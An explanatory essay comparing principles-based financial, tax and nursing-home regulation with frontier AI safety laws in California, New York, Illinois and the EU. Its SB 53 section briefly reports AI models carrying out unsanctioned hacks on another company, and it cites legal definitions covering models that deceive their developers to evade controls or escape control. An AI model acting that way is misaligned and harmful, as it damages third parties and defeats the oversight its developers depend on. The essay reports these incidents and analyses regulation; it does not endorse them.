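# When principles-based regulation works and when it fails, from financial conduct rules to frontier AI laws

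## What is principles-based regulation, and which AI laws use it?

Principles-based regulation sets out firms' main legal duties as broad statements of purpose, such as a duty to treat customers fairly, and leaves firms to work out how to meet them. It is usually contrasted with a detailed rulebook. Britain has had general principles for financial firms since the early 1990s. In the 2000s the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's main financial regulator, announced that it would rely more on its eleven Principles and less on the rest of its handbook, which ran to several thousand pages. The choice between principles and detailed rules has also been debated in tax, accounting and company law, and now in artificial intelligence. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to plan for severe risks but mostly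 let them decide what the plan contains.

Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, lists the FSA's four reasons for the change. The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct such as the mis-selling of financial products to the public, and that broad duties would last longer in a changing market. It also thought senior managers and small firms could understand broad duties, and that firms facing too many detailed rules tend to follow the letter of them and forget their purpose. Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, also records commercial and political motives. London was competing with New York for business, and the "principles-based" label helped it do so. The first ten Principles, issued in 1992, came mainly out of a power struggle between the FSA's predecessor and the industry's self-regulatory bodies. Critics thought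 the approach would allow standards to slip.

### Three ways to write a rule

In *Making a success of Principles-based regulation*, Black, Hopper and Band (2007) show three ways to write a single aim, that brokers should deal promptly and fairly with their customers' orders. The table below paraphrases the three versions, and its last column gives an AI safety duty in the same three forms. The AI duties are invented for illustration and appear in no law.

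| Kind of rule | Share dealing, after Black and colleagues | AI safety (invented illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule: a single precise test | Carry out every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. | Test every model for hacking ability for at least 500 hours before release. |
| Principle: a broad duty in evaluative words that states its purpose | Give due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. | Take reasonable care that your models do not cause or enable serious cyberattacks. |
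| Detailed rule: many conditions and exceptions, for a closer fit | Carry out customers' orders within one business day in listed circumstances, with definitions of "customer", "order" and "business day", and exceptions for large orders that are better handled slowly. | Before release, test for each listed type of attack, by listed methods, with testers who meet a definition of independence. Minor updates, as defined, are exempt. |

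A broker can check compliance with the bright-line rule using a clock and a calculator. But some customers with small orders would do better if the broker took longer, and a broker can avoid the deadline by bundling several small orders into one large one. Black and colleagues call this creative compliance, which means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The number of securities may also be a poor guide to which customers need protection. The AI version has the same weaknesses. A developer could satisfy it with five hundred hours of careless testing, and would not breach it if a model broke into somebody's computers during testing, because the duty is tied to release.

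The principle covers both of those cases, but the developer has to guess what a regulator or a court will accept as "reasonable care". Although the principle contains only one condition, a firm may have to weigh a dozen factors to apply it. The detailed rule is clearer about what the developer must do, but it takes longer to apply and doesn't cover anything its drafters failed to anticipate.

Black and colleagues score the three kinds on four qualities:

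| Kind of rule | Ease of application | Fit with purpose | Certainty | Scope for creative compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | High | Low | High | High |
| Principle | Depends | High | Depends | Low |
| Detailed rule | Low | High | High | High |

These entries are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and a couple are less reliable than they look. The authors concede that the detailed rule deserves its "High" for fit only if its list contains the right criteria. Its "High" for certainty is also doubtful. A year later Black argued that beyond some point more precision stops adding certainty, because each added condition brings more complexity, more gaps and more chances for one provision to contradict another.

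The two entries marked "Depends" matter most for what follows. A principle is certain, and fairly easy to apply, when the regulator, the firm and any court that might hear the case already agree on what it means. Where they don't, it is neither. (Black and colleagues write that no kind of rule can do well on more than three of the four qualities. Read literally, their table would let a principle manage all four if both of the "Depends" entries came out well, so presumably they think that unlikely.)

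All kinds of rules have some defects in common. Rule-makers have to guess about the future, and every rule covers some conduct they would have allowed and misses some they would have wanted to stop. A rule's wording also only partly determines how firms behave, because their attitude, their incentives and the regulator's approach to enforcement matter too.

A case against Citigroup shows why a regulator might want principles as well as specific rules. Five traders in the bank's London office built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds across many markets within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. At least one market closed. No rule forbade the strategy, because nobody writing the rules had imagined it. Black recounts that the FSA relied only on two Principles, one on care and diligence and the other on responsible organisation and risk management.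 The FSA fined the bank £4 million and took away its £9.96 million profit.

Black therefore advises using all three kinds in tiers, with principles at the top and precise rules beneath them where firms need to know exactly what to do. The principles would then cover whatever the rules miss.

### In the rulebook and in practice

A rulebook full of principles does not guarantee any particular way of regulating. Black separates the two. Principles-based regulation is *formal* when general, purpose-stating duties stand in the written rules as the fundamental obligations. It is *substantive* when the regulator works in a certain manner, and Black identifies five practices that mark it, any of which may be present without the others:

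- Regulator and firm discuss repeatedly, with reasons, what a duty means in particular cases, and read it in the light of its purpose.
- Enforcement begins with negotiation and moves up to heavier sanctions if the firm does not respond.
- The regulator looks at outcomes, described in terms of quality or conduct.
- Firms take on part of the job of working out how a duty applies to them.
- The regulator relies on firms' internal management systems and examines whether those systems can deliver the result it wants.

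Regulation can be principles-based on paper but not in practice. Black cites David Kershaw's study of the accounting provisions that applied to Enron, the American energy company whose collapse discredited US accounting regulation. Kershaw found that the corresponding British provisions contained almost identical principles and rules. On this account, the two countries differed mainly in how people applied them.

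The reverse happened in British Columbia, which practised principles-based regulation without having the principles in force. The province passed a securities law written as principles in 2004 but never brought it into force. Its securities commission still changed how it monitored firms and how it enforced the existing law. Black calls a regime with both the form and the practice "full". A regime is "polycentric" when trade associations, consultants or other outsiders also help to settle what the principles mean.

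The FSA's programme combined several ideas that are easy to confuse. One was broad duties. Another was outcomes-based regulation, in which the regulator states the result and leaves the method to the firm. The result can be quite exact, as with punctuality targets for train operators. A third was what Black and colleagues, following other scholars, call management-based regulation. For example, the FSA required each firm to review its business, find where conflicts of interest might arise, and write and carry out its own policy for handling them. The regulator named the topics a policy should cover and left most of the content to the firm. Management-based regulation is the closest precursor to the American AI laws.

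### California's SB 53

The American state laws have a common core. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should be required to publish and implement a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. The case for this requirement resembles the FSA's argument about durability. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that the companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and gives government the means to check their claims.

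California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

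A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer will apply, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the dangers of using its models inside the company. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

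Several reporting duties accompany the framework:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, and a large one must include summaries of its risk assessments.
- Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
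- A large developer must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer itself specifies.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause names only large developers, although several duties also bind smaller ones. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), a July 2026 summary of the law, gives the same thresholds, deadlines and penalty.

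Two more acts followed in the autumn. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), AB 1405 and SB 813 set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The legislature evidently expected its fixed thresholds to become outdated. A company that reached the same abilities with less computing power would fall outside the earlier act.

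Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover that year's hack by OpenAI's models. The law's definition of a critical safety incident suggests how this gap could arise. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The other requires a model to deceive its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody and costs well under $1 billion could fall outside all four.

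In the Citigroup case, the FSA could rely on a general duty of care where no specific rule applied. SB 53 mentions developers "taking due care", but only in the legislature's opening findings, which nobody can enforce. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both bills, told Pho the veto was a mistake.

SB 53 adds to developers' existing duties rather than replacing them, so other legal routes remain open. In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

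### New York's RAISE Act

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it was too vague. She signed the original bill in December 2025 with the legislature's agreement to change it. In her signing memorandum, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

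The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's thresholds and ten topics almost word for word, but its small changes in wording have fairly large effects. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. Under the New York act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. It also needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly.

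New York also sets up an office inside its Department of Financial Services, and large developers pay for it. They must file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it at least every two years, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day without one. The office can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. The Attorney General sues for breaches of the main duties, and the act gives private citizens no right to do so.

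Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Its law adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

All of these laws face opposition from the federal government. An executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed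 at AI model development. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, so the basic duty would remain, but in federal law. In August, KPMG (2026) still listed a challenge to the state laws as a possibility. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

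### The European Union's duties on general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates AI systems as products. General-purpose models do not fit this approach, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center observes, and the act covers them separately. Its strictest duties for these models, in Article 55, apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

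The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act as adopted, the duties apply from 2 August 2025 and the power to fine from 2 August 2026.

Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice to accompany the act, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the act. Under its safety chapter, signatories commit to producing a framework much like the one California requires. The European arrangement is therefore closer to Black's tiers than the American ones are, with a general duty in the statute and more specific commitments in the Code. It is also somewhat polycentric, because outsiders wrote those commitments.

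### Which parts are principles?

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, evaluative wording | Describe an approach to catastrophic risk, including the "adequacy" of safeguards; make no materially misleading statements | The same, with the description "in detail" | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; keep cybersecurity adequate; report incidents without undue delay |
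| Precise scope tests | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue | The same | 10²⁵ operations (a presumption) |
| Precise deadlines | Incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk; framework review every year; material changes published within 30 days | Incident reports in 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk; the same review and publication deadlines; disclosure statement every two years | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold |
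| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | European Commission, through the AI Office |

Only the European act contains a principle in the FSA's sense, a broad duty to deal with the risk itself. The evaluative words in the American acts, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, mostly concern what a document has to discuss. Each act requires a developer to publish a framework and makes it a violation to depart from it. Neither requires the developer to keep catastrophic risk below some level or to take reasonable care.

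Developers therefore largely choose which kind of rule they must follow. Promising to run a named test before every release creates something close to a bright-line rule, while promising "appropriate" testing creates a principle. The vaguer promise is harder to break, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer it. New York counters this incentive with the words "in detail" and an office that can make rules. California's act lets the Attorney General sue over a document that is not "compliant", but it doesn't require any official to tell developers, before a dispute, what a good framework would contain.

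## What do regulation scholars say broad principles need in order to work?

Black and colleagues thought that principles would work only if firms could find out in advance what the regulator would accept. Their 2007 article ends with eight preconditions for the FSA's approach. The last, which they call the most important, is a continuing dialogue in which firms think through what a principle means for their own business and the regulator commits to a view on whether their answer is good enough.

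### Eight preconditions and three lessons

In the authors' order, the preconditions are:

1. The regulator needs criteria for deciding where precise rules should accompany the principles. Firms need some "fixed points", meaning rules they can follow and know they are safe.
2. The regulator and trade bodies should be sparing with guidance. Worked examples help, because people apply vague rules by analogy, but a large pile of guidance leaves firms unsure whether they have read everything relevant.
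3. The regime should suit different kinds of firm. Small firms often just want someone to tell them what to do.
4. Supervision and enforcement should leave room for honest mistakes. One option is a defence for firms that took all reasonable steps to interpret and apply a principle in good faith.
5. The regulator should settle how far past enforcement cases bind other firms. Some cases end in a settlement, which reflects a bargain as much as a reading of the principle.
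6. The regulator should not use a new reading of a principle to get round the consultation and cost-benefit analysis that a new rule would require.
7. Both sides need different skills and attitudes. Supervisors have to make judgements and stand by them, and firms' compliance staff have to win arguments without a detailed rule to point to.
8. Regulator and firms should keep talking until they share an understanding of what the principles require.

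In the Citigroup case, for example, the FSA treated its principle of skill, care and diligence as a duty not to disrupt the orderly working of markets. Black and colleagues suspect the FSA would have had trouble getting such a duty through a consultation.

They drew up the list after discussions with firms, regulators and other groups, and published it in May 2007, before the financial crisis. Two of the three authors worked for the law firm Herbert Smith. Most of the items protect firms from an unpredictable regulator. None addresses whether the regulator has enough staff or can find out what a firm is really doing.

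In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, Ford (2010) argues that when the crisis came, regulators lacked capacity, an adequate understanding of complexity, and independence combined with diverse views. Ford is a legal scholar who had advised a Canadian government panel on securities regulation.

Capacity means enough staff, reliable information about firms, the expertise to check that information independently, and the confidence to doubt what firms say.

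Financial products had become so complex that regulators, and often the banks themselves, misjudged the risks. Ford argues that firms will interpret a broad term in their own interest when a product is new or hard to compare with others and nobody challenges them. The term's meaning will then "creep" towards more risk and less openness. She therefore accepts "prophylactic rules" for matters on which the whole system depends, such as how much capital a bank must hold. These are rather overcautious bright-line rules that protect something important until someone devises a better method.

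Independence was missing because regulators, banks and credit-rating agencies had come to see the markets in much the same way. Ford suggests hiring regulators partly for independence of mind and including a wider range of people in discussions of what principles mean. There is little evidence that wider participation helps. The FSA already had panels representing consumers and firms, and Ford admits that they did not prevent the failure of Northern Rock, a British bank. But the FSA had reportedly identified the danger in secret exercises in 2004, and she wonders what might have happened if the results had been public.

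Black's 2008 paper adds seven paradoxes, in which principles can have the opposite of their promised effect. They concern interpretation, communication, compliance, enforcement, internal management, ethics and trust.

### Six conditions

The lists overlap a good deal, and they reduce to six conditions.

| Condition | From Black and colleagues | From Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of what the duty means | Fixed points, restrained guidance, the role of past cases, consultation, dialogue | A wide range of people in the discussion |
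| Trust | Attitudes on both sides, dialogue | Trust tempered by scepticism about industry |
| Credible enforcement | Style of supervision and enforcement | Meaningful enforcement, which she takes for granted throughout |
| Provable breaches | Clarity about how the regulator will test compliance | Bright-line rules where complexity defeats judgement |
| Skilled enforcers | Regulators' skills | Staff numbers, expertise, independence |
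| Access to information | Nothing | Reliable information about firms |

Consultation belongs with shared understanding because both concern who decides what a duty means. Black and colleagues treat proof as part of enforcement, but the two are distinct, since a regulator may be willing to sue and still be unable to prove that a firm broke a vague duty. Complexity is covered under proof and expertise because it makes breaches harder to prove and expertise harder to find. This section leaves out the needs of small firms because the heaviest duties in the American AI laws fall only on large companies.

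### What did the 2008 crisis prove?

Ford argues that the financial crisis discredited hands-off supervision but not principles-based regulation. Many people concluded that principles-based regulation had failed, because its best-known champion, the FSA, had supervised Northern Rock.

She makes three main arguments. The most alarming products were traded in private markets exempt from the usual securities rules. Large parts of the American system had hardly any regulator, so how the rules were drafted made little difference there. And the United States, usually described as rules-based, did no better than Britain.

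Principles leave the details to firms, on the theory that firms know most about their own risks, and Ford concedes that this went badly wrong. In 2004 the American securities regulator, the SEC, let the leading investment banks use their own risk models to work out how much capital to hold, with very little checking. The banks overvalued assets that were hard to sell, underestimated rare but large losses and kept too little capital in reserve. Ford concludes that firms can fill in the details only if a capable regulator examines the result.

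Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, is more doubtful, although much of her evidence supports Ford. Before the crisis, the FSA ran two very different regimes under the same eleven Principles. It closely supervised how firms treated ordinary customers, relying almost entirely on one Principle. It was far more deferential towards the big banks' wholesale business, which could move abroad and which politicians wanted to keep in London. Black suggests the FSA's problem was arguably that it was not principles-based enough.

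Black's doubt is about trust, because after the crisis the FSA became much less willing to rely on senior managers' accounts of their own firms. She thinks this may have ended principles-based regulation in practice, even though the Principles stayed in the rulebook. She is also more critical of regulation scholars than Ford is. She writes that every regulatory technique failed at least once in the crisis. Scholars had never expected much of detailed rules, but they had praised principles and reliance on firms' internal controls, so she thinks the failures of those two should trouble them more.

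Neither scholar blames the wording of the rules, and the evidence seems to support them, since countries with quite different rulebooks had the same problems. Principles rely on a relationship between regulators and firms, and the scholars disagree about whether regulators can rebuild it.

Ford writes that principles-based regulation, properly understood, always includes a capable regulator and meaningful enforcement. This weakens her defence of it, because under that definition no failure of supervision could count against it.

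### Is "principles-based" an empty label?

Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, argues that the whole debate rests on the mistake of calling entire legal systems principles-based. A single provision can be more or less like a principle, but a large legal system contains provisions of every kind, and each affects how the others work. In American corporate law, for example, directors' general duties to their company read like principles, but courts have applied them so often, alongside more specific statutes, that they now work much like a body of rules. Cunningham concludes that nobody could design a truly principles-based system, and that it would be unwise to try.

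Cunningham thinks the label "principles-based" is popular mainly because it helps in contests over who gets to regulate. Delaware's judges used it to resist federal company law. British Columbia used it to challenge Ontario's dominance of Canadian securities regulation, and promoters of international accounting standards used it against American standards. He calls this a form of misleading advertising and would retire the label.

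Black mostly agrees with Cunningham in her reply. She accepts that principles and rules do not differ in strictly legal terms, and she thinks her distinction between formal and substantive regulation already addresses his point about whole systems. By 2010 she had moved even closer to his view. She wrote that calling a regime rules-based or principles-based "does not take us very far", and that it is better to ask what part each kind of rule plays.

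If so, the more useful questions about SB 53 are who decides whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate" and what happens if the developer and the Attorney General disagree. There is little point in arguing over whether the law is principles-based.

### Can anyone test the conditions?

A sceptic could object that these conditions cannot be used to predict failures, because whenever a principle fails, somebody can look back and find that trust or capacity was missing.

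The scholars' methods give the sceptic some support. Black and colleagues did not compare regimes that met their preconditions with regimes that didn't, and Ford worked backwards from a disaster. Success is also hard to define. Black expects the benefits and drawbacks of principles to appear at the same time in different parts of a regime, so a compliance officer and an investor could reach opposite verdicts on it. Black and colleagues call trust the hardest thing to evaluate, partly because the rules help to create it. The last of Black's paradoxes is that principles can help to build trust but cannot operate unless some already exists.

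Other conditions are easier to check beforehand. Anyone with access to the records can count an enforcer's staff, look up its powers to demand documents and list the cases it has brought. Ford reports that the SEC had seven people overseeing five large investment banks, which could have been checked before the financial crisis.

Ford also cites a 2009 study in which Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz found that banks did better between July 2007 and December 2008 in countries with stricter capital requirements and more independent supervisors. That fits her case for bright-line rules and for independence, but countries differ in many other ways. Many people credited Canada's strict capital rules when its banks came through the crisis well, but Ford notes that two International Monetary Fund researchers gave most of the credit to the banks' large base of insured retail deposits.

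The FSA's two regimes are a cleaner comparison because both had the same Principles and the same regulator. But the closeness of supervision, the political pressure and the banks' ability to leave all varied together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

The six conditions are therefore testable up to a point, if someone decides in advance what counts as meeting them. A broad duty that worked for years without one of them would be evidence that the condition is unnecessary, and failure with all six in place would show that the list is incomplete.

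### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that frontier AI regulation should begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop and release models safely, and should probably become more specific over time.

Their argument assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. If so, a regulator that wrote detailed rules straight away would probably choose the wrong ones, or ones that soon went out of date. Developers might then do only what the rules required and stop looking for anything better. The authors accept that principles give less certainty and cost more to enforce. They also treat the choice between principles and rules as a matter of degree, so one requirement might be ready for a precise rule years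 before another.

They say the plan depends on regulators closely overseeing how developers comply, and on governments urgently building the capacity for that oversight. Without it, developers could interpret the principles however they liked, as Ford says banks did, and regulators would learn too little to write good rules later.

The assumption about developers deserves the most suspicion, because regulators once made a similar one about banks. The investment banks in the SEC's scheme knew more about their own assets than any official did, but they also had reasons to choose flattering figures. Developers may likewise be best placed to improve a safety practice without having an incentive to do it.

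Lawmakers have followed only part of this advice. The European Union came closest by pairing general duties with a more specific code, but the act as adopted did not let the Commission fine providers during the first year. The American states required safety frameworks, largely without setting out a general principle first.

American law has since grown more specific, as the authors expected, though New York and Illinois mostly added procedural requirements to California's model. Close oversight has developed more slowly, and SB 53 appoints no supervisor to examine developers continuously.

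### A fixed point: the computing threshold

SB 53 does contain one precise test, its threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that has never come near that figure can be sure the act does not apply to it, without guessing how a court would view its models.

Ford's test is that a precise rule is appropriate when it is simple to describe, simple to verify, fairly stable and a good stand-in for the broader goal. The threshold is simple to describe, but it is harder to verify because the developer holds the records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train its models have typically been too high.

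The same article casts doubt on whether the threshold is a good proxy for dangerous abilities. Anthropic reported that it had trained most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. When a company can build a leading model with less computing than the law anticipated, the threshold no longer separates the most capable models from the rest.

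Anthropic is probably still covered, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and "most" suggests that at least one of its models crossed it. It would then still have to publish a safety framework and follow it. But any duty that the law attaches to a frontier model rather than its developer would not apply to Anthropic's models below the threshold, however capable they were. A rival that kept every model below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, even if its models were just as dangerous.

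This assumes that the company counts operations the way the statute requires, which matters for a model near the threshold. If a published total covered only initial training, and the legal total also included later fine-tuning, a model could exceed the threshold even though its published total was below it.

Lowering the number would bring in more companies, but the new number would go out of date as well. Replacing it with a phrase such as "highly capable model" would create the opposite problem. Ford recalls that Montana once told drivers only to go no faster than was "reasonable and prudent". The state repealed that limit in 1999, after its Supreme Court had held it unconstitutionally vague. (She adds that speed limits and securities regulation are not really analogous, and AI is further away still.)

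The European act takes a middle course. Its threshold is lower than SB 53's, so it may well cover some models that SB 53 does not. The threshold also creates only a presumption, so a model below it may still be subject to the stricter duties.

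## How do regulators and firms come to agree on what a vague rule means?

A company can tell from the computing threshold whether SB 53 applies to it, but the act has no number for deciding whether its safeguards are "adequate". More precise wording might not help. Black argues that certainty comes from agreement among the people who apply a rule. In a Sydney lecture, *Principles based regulation* (2007), she gave the example of "consideration", which in contract law means what each side gives in return for the other's promise. The term is clear to lawyers but not to most other people.

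Scholars use the term "interpretive community" for a group that shares an understanding of what a rule means. For a financial rule, the group includes the regulator's staff, the firms, their advisers and any judges who might decide a case.

Black distinguishes certainty about what a rule means from predictability about how the regulator will react. Every firm under a principle faces interpretive risk, the risk that the regulator or a court will later reject its reading. She thinks firms can accept some of this risk if they know that the regulator will respect a reasonable attempt to comply. They also want to know that enforcement staff won't later punish them for a plan that a supervisor accepted.

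### How conversation produces agreement

Black calls the discussions between a regulator and a firm "regulatory conversations". A firm works out what a principle means for its business and presents that interpretation to the regulator. The regulator responds based on the principle's purpose, and the firm changes its plans or argues back. As the regulator gives similar answers to similar questions, the principle's meaning becomes more settled. Consultants and lawyers help spread that meaning when they design compliance systems for their clients.

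Trade bodies can also help settle what a rule means. Black recounts that the FSA cut its money-laundering rules to two pages and relied mainly on guidance from an industry group. The FSA also began to "confirm" guidance written by trade bodies. A firm could defend itself by showing that it had followed confirmed guidance, and the FSA promised not to treat a departure from the guidance as a breach.

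Agreement is harder when the people involved have learned to interpret rules differently. Regulators tend to ask what a rule is for and what would follow from each reading. They may decide each case on its merits, and they sometimes bring a case partly to send a message to other firms. Lawyers expect earlier decisions to carry weight and courts to follow familiar methods of interpretation. Black admits she is exaggerating the contrast, but it would explain a complaint she often heard, that managers liked the FSA's approach while lawyers and compliance staff did not.

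### Braithwaite's theory of legal certainty

John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, published a general theory of legal certainty in 2002 and applied it to tax in *Making tax law more certain* the following year. The tax version runs as follows:

1. In simple and stable areas, rules can make the law certain.
2. In complex and changing areas, the legislature should start with overarching principles and make them binding. One of the principles for tax would be a general ban on avoidance.
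3. The legislature should then write rules for the complex area.
4. If a rule and a principle conflict, the principle should win. The rules are there to help people apply the principle.

The fourth step is the unusual one. Courts often use a law's purpose to interpret a rule, but Braithwaite would let the purpose override it. A company could no longer rely on a gap between two tax rules, because a scheme that obeyed every rule could still break the principle.

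Braithwaite's scheme fits badly with Black and colleagues' advice that firms need some "fixed points", because an honest taxpayer who followed a rule exactly could in theory still lose. The law would be more certain only if taxpayers, officials and judges mostly agreed on what the principle required. Picciotto, in *Constructing Compliance*, also supports combining purposive principles with detailed rules in tax law, and argues that a rule's meaning can emerge and change as officials and taxpayers deal with each other.

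### What nursing-home inspectors agreed on

Braithwaite's confidence in vague words comes partly from nursing-home regulation. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, after negotiations with the industry, unions and consumer groups. One called for a "homelike environment" and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. Critics dismissed the standards as "motherhood statements". Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, recall that they agreed with the critics at the time and were embarrassed to describe the standards to American regulators. Most American inspectors checked compliance with more than a thousand federal and state regulations.

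The researchers then tested whether Australian inspectors could apply the standards consistently. They chose 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, with a mix of sizes and owners. In each home, an experienced nurse did her own inspection at the same time as the usual government team of two or three. The nurse and the team could not discuss the standards during the visit. Each side then rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before they compared ratings.

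Three earlier American studies had also sent two teams to the same homes. The table gives the results as Braithwaite and Braithwaite report them.

| Place | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales and Victoria | 50 homes; a government team and an independent nurse at the same time | Same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes before discussion and 94% after it; reliability of 0.93 for total scores, where 1 is perfect |
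| Wisconsin | 20 homes; a state team, then a federal team about a month later | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 homes; two teams at the same time | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 homes; two teams a day apart | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |

The gap is large, but the figures do not measure quite the same thing. The Australian percentages count every rating, including the satisfactory ones, while the American ones count only the faults that both teams recorded. Two inspectors who agreed that a home met 480 rules and disagreed about 20 would show high agreement on the Australian measure and very low agreement on the American one. This difference may not explain the whole gap. For 12 of the 31 Australian standards, fewer than half of the homes had passed, and the nurse and the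 team agreed about failures as often as about passes.

Timing also matters, since the American study with simultaneous visits found far more agreement than the other two. But delay can't easily explain the rest of the gap. Homes would normally fix faults between visits, yet in Wisconsin and Tennessee the later team found many more faults than the earlier one.

More rules give inspectors more ways to record the same fault under different rule numbers. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept this but reply that it is no comfort to a nursing home that is treated inconsistently.

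They base their explanation on 103 inspections they watched in the two countries. An Australian team could go through the evidence on all 31 standards together, and it had to explain each rating to the home's managers. American teams had far too many regulations to do the same. They tended to decide what was wrong with a home and then look for a regulation to cite. They might find one, several or none, depending on how hard they looked, so the extra rules gave them more discretion.

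Inspectors also ignored rules that made no sense in a particular case. In Chicago, an inspector found a man and a woman whose adjoining rooms shared a toilet, which the regulations forbade. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either would have been upsetting, so he did not enforce the rule, but he warned the managers that another inspector might.

The standards for Australian homes stayed vague, but everyone knew that inspectors would interpret subjective words according to residents' views. Two teams of inspectors might never agree on what good food is, but they could agree on whether the people in a home liked their meals. Similarly, they took "privacy" to mean the kind of privacy that mattered to the resident in question.

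The homes learned to read the standards in the same way. About 93 per cent of Australia's directors of nursing had attended a course on them. When the researchers asked 410 directors to rate their own homes, their ratings matched the inspectors' 92 per cent of the time on average. (They did this soon after an inspection, so some may already have heard the inspectors' opinions.)

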